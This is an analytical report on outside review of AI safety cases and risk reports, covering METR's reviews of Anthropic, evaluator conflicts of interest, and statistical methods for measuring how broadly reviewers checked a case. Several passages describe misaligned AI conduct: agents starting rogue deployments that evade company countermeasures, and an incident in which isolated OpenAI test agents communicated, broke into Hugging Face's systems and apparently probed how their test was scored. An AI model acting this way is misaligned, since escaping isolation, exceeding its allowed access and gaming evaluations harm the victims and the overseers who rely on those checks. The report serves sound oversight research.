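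METR reviewed the February and March 2026 versions of this report. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version, because it received that version first. This is good practice because it lets readers see how sound the developer's work was before the reviewers helped improve it.

METR's reviewers also said they would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic didn't have it when deciding whether to release the model. So METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the assessment would have justified the release in February.

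In the third review, the assessment supported its conclusion less well than in the first two. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim, and said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

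Much of the criticism concerned another use of the employee survey. The sample was small, the response options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even a unanimous small survey is weak evidence. If a tenth of relevant staff thought a model could replace them, a random sample of 20 would have a 12% chance of including none of them.

These flaws are more a matter of survey research than of machine learning. METR could draw on its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar questions. Reviewers can evidently find flaws outside their main field if they have some relevant experience, like the generalists in the flaw-finding model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) takes into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

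METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, but it found the evidence adequate in the first report and inadequate in the third. A board that recorded only the agreement might trust Anthropic's next report more than it should. Similarly, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, considers current models unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but for reasons that don't depend on developers' tests of the models' intentions. It wants developers to fix or clearly acknowledge the weaknesses of these tests before future decisions rely on the tests.

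It is less clear whether outsiders reviewed Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. METR lists no review of it among its publications up to 26 August, but METR or another organisation may have reviewed it later.

### When the reviewer writes the assessment

In May 2026, METR published its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR studied whether *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start running inside these companies without human knowledge or permission, which is called a *rogue deployment*. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

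Writing the assessment gave METR more freedom than reviewing Anthropic's reports had. It could choose which risk to examine and what evidence to ask for, whereas a reviewer of a finished document tends to follow its outline. METR could also publish without the companies' approval. For the 2025 review, Anthropic could check the text for confidential information before publication, although it made no changes.

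METR disclosed that a company could still leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and could have that information removed or anonymised. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor very relevant.

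The results are harder to interpret because companies can leave silently. If six companies joined such an exercise and two left because their results were embarrassing, the published report would cover only the four with reassuring results. Readers couldn't tell whether any other companies had taken part.

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

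Readers can check little of this for themselves. In a statement on the redactions (reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR explains that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies to accelerate too.

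That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent outsiders from following the reviewers' reasoning, which Tucker would want them to do when so few people agree. One solution is to let a second group with different training read the same confidential evidence. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group might well reach different conclusions.

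METR has ties to Anthropic, but its staff have still drawn conclusions unwelcome to the company. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

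OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the incident in August. Outsiders can study the agents' messages only if OpenAI supplies them, and METR lists its investigation as a partnership, so any gap in OpenAI's records could affect all three reports.

Separate investigators are more useful for questions of interpretation. Anyone with the logs can count the agents that took part, but the purpose of the attack is harder to establish. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Another group reading the same messages could reasonably disagree, and the two explanations may call for different safeguards.

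OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models had compromised other organisations' systems. Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside these companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. This is mostly true of the causes, but the victims may notice the effects. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to agents in its own tests.

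### Whether companies act on the findings

Anthropic revised its reports after METR's questions, but there is little public evidence that companies usually make their systems safer in response to outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be credible safety hazards by developers' own published standards.

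Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

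This definition suits a study of public accountability, but it can't show how often companies act. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps to avoid revealing a weakness or because its own staff had already found it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings (57%), and the public record would look the same. A correction to a risk report, such as the one Anthropic made about training pressure, might not count either, because it doesn't change the system.

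Public records also leave out unpublished findings, and a published finding may be wrong, in which case the company has nothing to fix. The main figures combine every kind of evaluator, so they don't show whether companies respond more often to broad teams than to narrow ones.

Because few developer responses are documented, people deciding whether to rely on a safety case can see that an evaluator raised a serious concern but often can't see whether the developer addressed it. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, verification and follow-up, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and financial industries.

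### Evaluators inside the companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in more established industries, including extensive use of non-public information. After the incidents of that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work more closely with their staff, which partly addresses this complaint.

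OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive early versions of models, source code, training data and access to researchers, depending on the task:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards.
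- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct problems.

These organisations will examine different questions, so they should find more than four teams repeating the same test would. But all four tasks concern how models behave or how OpenAI tests and monitors them. None covers, for example, whether managers under commercial pressure would stop a training run. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire may end up judging models it helped to correct.

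OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. These two aims can require different people. A specialist who can repeat OpenAI's tests is well placed to validate a claim, but someone with another background may be more likely to notice that the company has tested the wrong thing. When a company chooses its own evaluators, it may choose people who share its view of which risks matter.

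Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture and will have access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies, and a critical evaluation could hurt sales of those tools. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

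Refusing payment doesn't remove every such incentive. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, but that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR acknowledges that these benefits encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies. NPR reports that METR works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

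Such ties are hard to avoid because only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. The companies also hire many of their potential critics. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in these fields.

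People who share offices, friends and career prospects may also share assumptions, even when none of them is trying to please a company. A disclosure form can reveal a contract more easily than it can reveal shared assumptions. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate AI too. Some of them would need technical help, but they could bring outlooks that are rare among the usual evaluators.

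More evaluators would achieve little if they all had to rush. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its scope and then received only four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The DeepMind reviewers needed three months for a single round of comments, so a mixed team could not have done the same work in so little time.

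Deeper access won't necessarily produce better evidence either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of ensuring that evaluators' results are useful. An evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff can ask better questions, but may come to accept their answers too easily.

### A broad report that assesses no single system

The International AI Safety Report draws on a far wider group than any of these reviews. It describes for policymakers what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD back the report. Contributors to the 2026 edition include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the safety engineering specialist John McDermid.

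The report doesn't assess whether a particular system is safe enough for a stated use, so its wide backing can't make a developer's safety case more credible. A board could still use it to find weak points in one. An October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cited a study of the length of software or research tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time. Measured by how long a person would need, that length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. This is a good reason to question any older safety case that relies on a model being bad at long tasks, as Anthropic's first sabotage report did. Someone would have to test a new model to find out whether the argument still holds for it.

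## How breadth of review could be measured

There is no established way to measure how broadly outsiders have reviewed a safety case, but ecologists, software engineers and climate scientists have methods that measure parts of this breadth. The coverage table described below is new, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions.

### Why counting names fails

The easiest way to measure breadth is to count the people, institutions or countries that took part. Six people from three organisations reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, and all six read it. But according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, only two worked through the logic of every step. Each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work.

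*Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice* (Pham, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of consensus. An *aggregative* consensus is a tally of individual opinions, as in a survey. A *collaborative* consensus is a position a team works out together, often by dividing the work between people with different expertise, so that no member can check all of it. Pham argues that both sceptics and a prominent defender of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, have mistakenly treated its position as a tally. A joint review of a safety case is also collaborative, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people checked a given claim.

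The number of institutions or countries represented is also a poor measure of a review's breadth. Nine evaluators from nine countries may all have learned to test models from the same few papers, while three colleagues at one university may between them know about model testing, shutdown procedures and network attacks.

### A coverage table

A more informative record has a row for each claim in the safety case and a column for each kind of knowledge needed to check the claims. The board marks a cell "examined" only if an outsider with competence in that field and enough access examined the claim. The table below does this for the cyber safety case introduced earlier. It assumes that the panel had an evaluator, a safety engineer and an attack specialist, and that the engineer saw only a summary of the shutdown procedure.

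| Claim | Model testing | Safety engineering | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives no real help with known attacks | Examined | Not needed | Examined |
| The system poses no risk of new kinds of attack | Examined | Examined | Examined |
| The company will take the system offline within a day if necessary | Not needed | Summary only | Not needed |

The entries should also record what the reviewer did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes between rerunning a developer's tests, checking whether the tests measure the right thing, and checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. Someone who checks only the design of a test can't catch errors that appear when it runs. Reviewers sometimes receive information they can't check. In its 2025 review, METR received Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into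 newer models but could not directly verify them, so the entry for that claim should be "told" rather than "checked".

The panel in the table examined five of the six cells that matter, or 83%, but that average doesn't show that nobody with enough access examined the shutdown claim. Suppose a safety case needs three claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and each review of a claim independently has an 80% chance of catching an error. If one panel reviews the first two claims twice each, never reviews the third, and finds nothing wrong, there is still a 10.8% chance that at least one claim is wrong. If a second panel reviews each claim once and finds nothing wrong, that chance is 6.4%, even though it did three reviews instead of four, because it left no claim unexamined.

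A board should therefore look first at the least examined claim that the conclusion depends on. But some claims are alternatives, and only one of them has to be true. Google DeepMind's argument requires only that its model lack either stealth or situational awareness, so a gap in the review of one matters less when there is strong evidence that the model lacks the other.

### A diversity index

Ecologists measure the variety of species in a habitat with an index that anyone can also calculate for a panel:

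D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The index is the probability that two random draws from the panel pick people from different fields, if the same person can be drawn twice. It equals 1 − Σp², where each p is the share of reviewers from one field. A panel of three evaluators scores 0. Two evaluators and an engineer score 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44. An evaluator, an engineer and an attack specialist score 0.67.

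The formula is well established, but it is a poor measure of whether a panel can find flaws. Replacing the engineer with a marine biologist leaves the score at 0.67. Adding two more evaluators to the mixed panel lowers it to 0.56, although the larger panel can find every flaw the smaller one could. The score also depends on how someone sorts people into fields. Three evaluators who test for cyber, biological and sabotage risks respectively score 0 if model testing counts as one field, but 0.67 if each kind of testing counts as its own field.

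The statistician C. R. Rao proposed a version that gives more weight to pairs of categories that differ more. For a review panel, the weights would have to reflect how differently people from two fields make mistakes, which someone would first have to measure.

### Estimating how often reviewers err together

The effective number of reviewers depends on how strongly their errors correlate. There seem to be no published estimates for people who review AI safety cases, but the calculation is standard. Suppose two reviewers have read old documents with 100 flaws that have since come to light. Each reviewer missed 40 of them, and both missed the same 28. Independent reviewers with these miss rates would have missed only about 16 together. The correlation between their misses is

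(0.28 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.5.

Few reviewers have a record this long. With only 20 old flaws, two reviewers who err independently can easily show a correlation of 0.2 by chance. The correlation also doesn't show why they missed the same flaws. A reviewer from another field may notice what two similar people overlook, but is less likely to notice a flaw that is hard for anyone to spot.

Without a list of known flaws, a board can compare what reviewers wrote before they talked to each other. It needs their first answers because later ones may reflect pressure. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. But METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR was very unsure how much the follow-up had pressured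 them.

Shared false alarms are also informative, because two reviewers who make the same mistaken objection probably share an assumption and may also overlook the same flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a search for software defects by several AI agents, documents three cases in which the agents unanimously supported a wrong finding.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many animals in a second catch have marks. This is called *capture-recapture*. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. If two reviewers work separately and find a and b flaws, with c in common, the estimated total is

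ab / c.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first found, so presumably found half of all the flaws, which would make the total 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither found.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the document has ten more flaws of a kind that neither reviewer can see, the true total is 30 and 14 remain, but the estimate of remaining flaws is still four. The same error can occur when some flaws are just harder to find. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of ten easy flaws and 10% of ten hard ones. On average, each finds 10 flaws and they share 8.2, so the formula gives a total of about 12. Together they will have found nearly 12, so the document seems to have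 almost no flaws left when about eight remain.

Variety among reviewers causes the opposite error. Suppose a document has ten testing flaws and ten operational flaws. An evaluator catches 80% of the testing flaws and 10% of the operational ones, and an engineer does the reverse. Each finds nine flaws on average, but only 1.6 of them are the same, so the formula gives a total of about 51 when the actual number is 20. A board using this method on a broad panel should have at least two people from each field work independently, and make a separate estimate for each field.

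The board can't tell from two lists alone which error has occurred. The lists provide three counts of flaws: those found only by the first reviewer, only by the second, and by both. The board wants to know four things, which are the total number of flaws, the two reviewers' catch rates, and how far their misses depend on each other. The formula gets an answer by assuming that there is no dependence. Lists from three reviewers provide seven counts, which is enough to estimate the dependence within each pair, but not any further dependence among all three.

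Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the method on real inspections, in which professionals at NASA read eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Each document had six to eight readers. The researchers formed every possible group of each size from those readers and compared each group's estimate with the known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the *jackknife*, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k reviewers, it takes the number of flaws that only one reviewer found, multiplies it by (k − 1)/k, and adds the result to the total number found so far. If four reviewers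 find 16 flaws, and eight of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 16 + 8 × 3/4, or 22.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method tends to give low estimates, and that a correction based on earlier inspections improves them. Reviewers of AI safety cases don't yet have enough earlier inspections to make this correction.

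Capture-recapture is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If several similar reviewers find mostly different flaws, many more probably remain. For the first safety argument in Greenwell and colleagues' study, the formula gives 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68 fallacies, but this estimate is unreliable because the two readers treated repetitions differently. A board would need rules for what counts as one flaw, and separate counts for serious and trivial flaws.

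Reviewers must also compile their lists independently. Anthropic sent METR a draft of its internal review of the Opus 4.6 report, so any overlap between the two reviews may exist because METR read the draft, rather than because both reviews found the same problems independently.

### Planting known flaws

A board can measure competence more directly by planting flaws in a copy of the document and counting how many the reviewers report. One obvious planted flaw could have revealed that QinetiQ wasn't reading the Nimrod reports. A set with flaws from each column of the coverage table could show which kinds the panel tends to miss.

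The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that planted faults could also help estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find eight of ten planted faults and 12 real ones, they seem to catch 80% of faults, so there should be 15 real ones in total. Briand and colleagues report the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers catch only 40% of the real faults, the total is 30.

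The number of planted flaws matters too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one of the AI models tested found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that each had one, but only 39% in files that each had nine. If people behave similarly, a document full of planted flaws will make its reviewers look worse than they are. But a test with few flaws is imprecise, since a reviewer who finds four of five could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. It is therefore better to plant one or two flaws in each of many documents.

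Using real flaws that somebody discovered later avoids the problem of artificial ones. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) measures what share of known vulnerabilities AI reviewers find in 40 changes to one organisation's code. Outside bug hunters, hired testers and the organisation's own engineers had found these vulnerabilities, so the test is unlikely to include kinds of flaws that all three tend to miss. The test also doesn't count false alarms. Measuring those requires some documents with no known flaws.

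AI risk reports already provide some material for such tests. METR (2026) raised objections to the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR removed two significant and six minor ones in its later review. A board could give that version to new reviewers and count how many of these eight objections they raise. But the list is public, so reviewers could look up the answers, and it contains only flaws that METR was able to find.

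### Recording agreement separately from evidence

The IPCC has long reported agreement among experts separately from the evidence. Under guidance it issued in 2010, its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. These levels are judgements, and authors report probabilities on a different scale, where "likely", for example, means at least 66%.

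Rating agreement and evidence separately makes it clear when experts agree on a conclusion that has little evidence behind it. If six reviewers all believe that a model can't evade monitoring, but only one small experiment has tested this, a board would see "high agreement, limited evidence" and could ask for more experiments. But the authors who reach a conclusion also rate the agreement on it, and the rating doesn't show which kinds of experts agree. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, which is closer to a record of who reviewed what.

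For each claim it reviews, METR rates the information Anthropic provided, the quality of Anthropic's analysis, and how much METR agrees with the claim. A reader who saw only the agreement rating would miss any problems with the analysis.

AI disclosure rules require less detail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give regulators any available reports from external evaluators and explain why they chose those evaluators. Neither requires a list of which evaluator examined which claim. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that no prescribed standards for third-party assessment existed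 and that evaluators' different methods made their results hard to compare. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed measure the depth of an audit, not its breadth.

### Two AI reviews on the coverage table

The next table applies the method to the review of Google DeepMind's safety case and METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. It includes only some of the claims, and another assessor might choose different columns.

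| Claim | Machine learning | Safety engineering | Company security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: severe harm requires both great stealth and situational awareness | Examined | Examined | No specialist listed |
| Google DeepMind: the model lacks at least one of these | Examined, from published results | Not needed | Not needed |
| Google DeepMind: the argument still holds for the model's immediate successors | Examined | Examined | Not needed |
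| Anthropic: its training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Examined, with private information | Not needed | Not needed |
| Anthropic: the model could not hide such goals from tests | Examined, with private information | Not needed | Not needed |
| Anthropic: the model's limits, with security and monitoring, make serious harm very difficult | Examined, with private information | Unknown | Unknown |

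The DeepMind reviewers list their team's fields, which don't include company security. They had no details of how Google oversees the people and systems that use the model, so even a security specialist could have done little with the published text. At the end, they went back to their first notes and found significant points that nobody had developed, including that a model needs no stealth where monitoring is ineffective. A careful record would mark this point as raised but not pursued.

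METR says only that a small team did its review and doesn't list the members' fields, so "unknown" doesn't mean the team lacked a safety engineer or a security specialist. METR did ask Anthropic about its safeguards, and recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring by trying to defeat it. One sentence about who examined the safeguards would be enough to fill in both cells.

METR's ratings also show the problem with averages. It assessed 15 claims, agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. The claim it was uncertain about was that the model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought weaknesses in these tests also weakened the case on three of the eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. A board deciding before release would not have had the record of public use that reassured METR, and might have had to treat the claim as essential.

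Each row also needs a date and a model, because a table that was complete in February can be out of date by April. METR notes that the claims in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report apply to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to the later Claude Mythos Preview. METR's review covers only the report's section on automated research, so the rest of the table for that report would be blank.

### How developers could game the measures

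A developer who knows that a board counts filled cells in the coverage table can fill them easily. The simplest way is to choose a qualified reviewer from each field who already shares the company's view of the risk. The table wouldn't show this, but planting flaws in the assessment and comparing each reviewer's verdict with their past ones might. It would be safer for the board or a regulator to choose the reviewers.

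A company can also add token reviewers. It could invite a nurse to one meeting about a system that suggests drug doses, ignore what she says, and mark the cell for hospital practice "examined". To prevent this, the board could require written findings from each reviewer, a record of what they saw and for how long, and the company's reply. The nurse should also be able to say that one meeting wasn't enough.

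The company can also show reviewers only the strong parts of its case. If it writes the list of claims used to measure breadth, it can leave out a weak claim or combine it with a strong one. Splitting strong claims into many entries raises the average without any new scrutiny. The board should therefore write the list from the whole safety case before anyone names a reviewer, and ask reviewers to report what they requested but didn't receive.

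The statistical measures also have weaknesses. Reviewers who share notes will find more flaws in common, which lowers the capture-recapture estimate and makes the document look cleaner, so they should send their first lists directly to the board. A company that plants its own test flaws can make them easy to find, so someone independent of both the company and the panel should plant them.

These measures don't help if unfavourable reviews are never published. A company that could keep the existence of a review secret could commission five and publish only the most favourable. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, although METR says it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never come out.

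## How much weight breadth should get in an acceptance decision

A board that knows which outsiders examined which claims must still decide how much weight to give the breadth of their review. It could ignore the mix of reviewers and judge only the safety case, or refuse any case that lacks a minimum mix. It could also use breadth to break ties, adjust its confidence in the case according to breadth, or wait until a wide range of experts agree. The choice among these five rules depends on what a broad review is evidence of.

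### Evidence about the argument, not the system

The range of people who reviewed a safety case helps show whether the argument built on the test results has a flaw that nobody has noticed. It shouldn't be counted alongside those results as evidence that the model is harmless, because a model that can help criminals break into networks is just as dangerous after people from ten professions have read its safety case.

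This kind of evidence fits naturally into Assurance 2.0. As Barrett and colleagues describe the method, the developer argues that the system is safe, people search for defeaters, and someone then decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The breadth of the search affects how reassuring it is to find no defeaters. Barrett and colleagues want variety to start inside the company, with cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and AI experts on the team that writes a cyber safety case. If the company's safety engineers have already removed most of the operational flaws, an outside engineer has fewer left to find.

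Assurance 2.0 also has a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

In the flaw-finding model, a clean review by one evaluator leaves the board 79.5% confident that a safety case has no serious flaw. Reviewers in that model never raise false alarms, so a second clean review raises the board's confidence more when it was less likely to be clean. A second evaluator would find nothing 97.3% of the time, so a clean review from them raises confidence only to 81.8%. An engineer who catches 80% of operational flaws would find nothing 86.4% of the time, so a clean review from the engineer raises it to 92.1%.

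Breadth can be direct evidence when a safety case makes claims about what people accept. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, and that explains how affected people or their representatives can understand and accept the trade-offs. If a hospital claims that patients accept a loss of privacy but has consulted only doctors, the narrow consultation weakens that claim, though not the claim that its AI system recommends the right drug.

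### What 95% confidence would take

In Barrett and colleagues' example with seven components, a board needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Suppose the board starts out 97% confident in each component, which makes it only 81% confident in the conclusion. It then has each component checked by an outsider who would catch 80% of errors, and no errors are found. Confidence in each component rises to 99.4%, and confidence in the conclusion to 95.8%. If none of the outsiders can judge one of the seven components, that component stays at 97% and confidence in the conclusion reaches only 93.5%, which misses the target.

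Real components may start much lower. To illustrate the method, Barrett and colleagues assign probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to three claims: that the company would detect any new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise its safety case within five more days, and take the system offline within one more day. After they allow for doubts about the assumptions behind these claims, multiplying the probabilities gives 20% confidence that the whole process takes at most seven days. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. They total more than 100%, so it gives no confidence.

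Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantified confidence and one of whom had a positive view. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, think the absolute values mean little and recommend using them for comparisons, such as deciding where more work would help most. For breadth, a comparison is often enough. If the shutdown claim is the weakest component and no engineer has examined it, the board knows to ask an engineer next.

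Assurance 2.0 also lets assessors raise a calculated value by hand, because a thorough case with many small steps otherwise scores worse than a careless one with few. A board should be wary of using this adjustment to reward a long list of reviewers. Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### Whether fifty copies of a model make a broad panel

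Varied human experts are expensive, so Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model to estimate probabilities instead. They adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They made the model's output more random to get more varied answers. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points.

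The researchers tested this panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better *calibrated* than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that events it rated 70% likely came closer to happening 70% of the time. It did better even though the human forecasters could sometimes draw on more than six months of later news. But a calibrated forecaster may still be uninformative. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which 40 would happen. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the humans'.

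Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. The panel gave a 67% probability to the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 73% to the worry that attackers' own data undermines the tests. Seven of the eight estimates lay between 62% and 73%, too close together to help much in deciding which worry to investigate first. The other was 19%, for the worry that a model schemes to resist retraining. Over ten runs of the whole procedure, the estimates had standard deviations of only four to seven percentage points.

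This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but ten runs of one model can all make the same mistake. Assigning roles may not help much either, since students who read documents from different assigned perspectives found much the same defects. Fifty judges whose errors were as strongly correlated as those of the AI judges in Kohli's experiment would count as about 2.2 independent judges, and copies of a single model are probably even more alike. The weighting is also a problem, because it gave the most influence to the copies that changed their answers least between rounds, and those copies may not be the most accurate.

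So agreement among copies of one model adds little breadth. The copies can still help people find overlooked defeaters, because people can check each suggestion. Barrett and colleagues propose mixing human experts with models, which would make a panel broader if experts and models tend to make different mistakes. Researchers could test that by comparing their errors on the same forecasting questions.

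### Judging only the argument, setting a minimum or breaking ties

A board that ignores breadth can't be swayed by an impressive list of names. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give some support to this approach in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which proposes a way to grade *safety frameworks*, the policies that describe how a company will keep risks acceptable. They consider agreement among experts only weak evidence that a framework would work, weaker than empirical results, partly because the experts may be biased.

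That ranking makes sense when an experiment addresses the point in dispute. If six experts agree that a model can't break into a network and it then does so in a test, the board should believe the test. But a test covers only what its designers thought to check. If a model fails all 50 of its hacking tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample, its true success rate on such tasks is probably below 6%. That result is no evidence about what the model could do after criminals retrain it. A board that judges only the argument depends on its own members to notice this gap, and they may overlook the same things as the developer.

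A required minimum would prevent the worst gaps. The most useful version requires at least one competent outsider with enough access to have examined each claim the conclusion needs, instead of requiring a set number of reviewers. A board can apply this without estimating probabilities, and a company in a hurry to launch can't easily argue its way around it. But people can satisfy a minimum without doing the work. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so a rule requiring one would have changed nothing.

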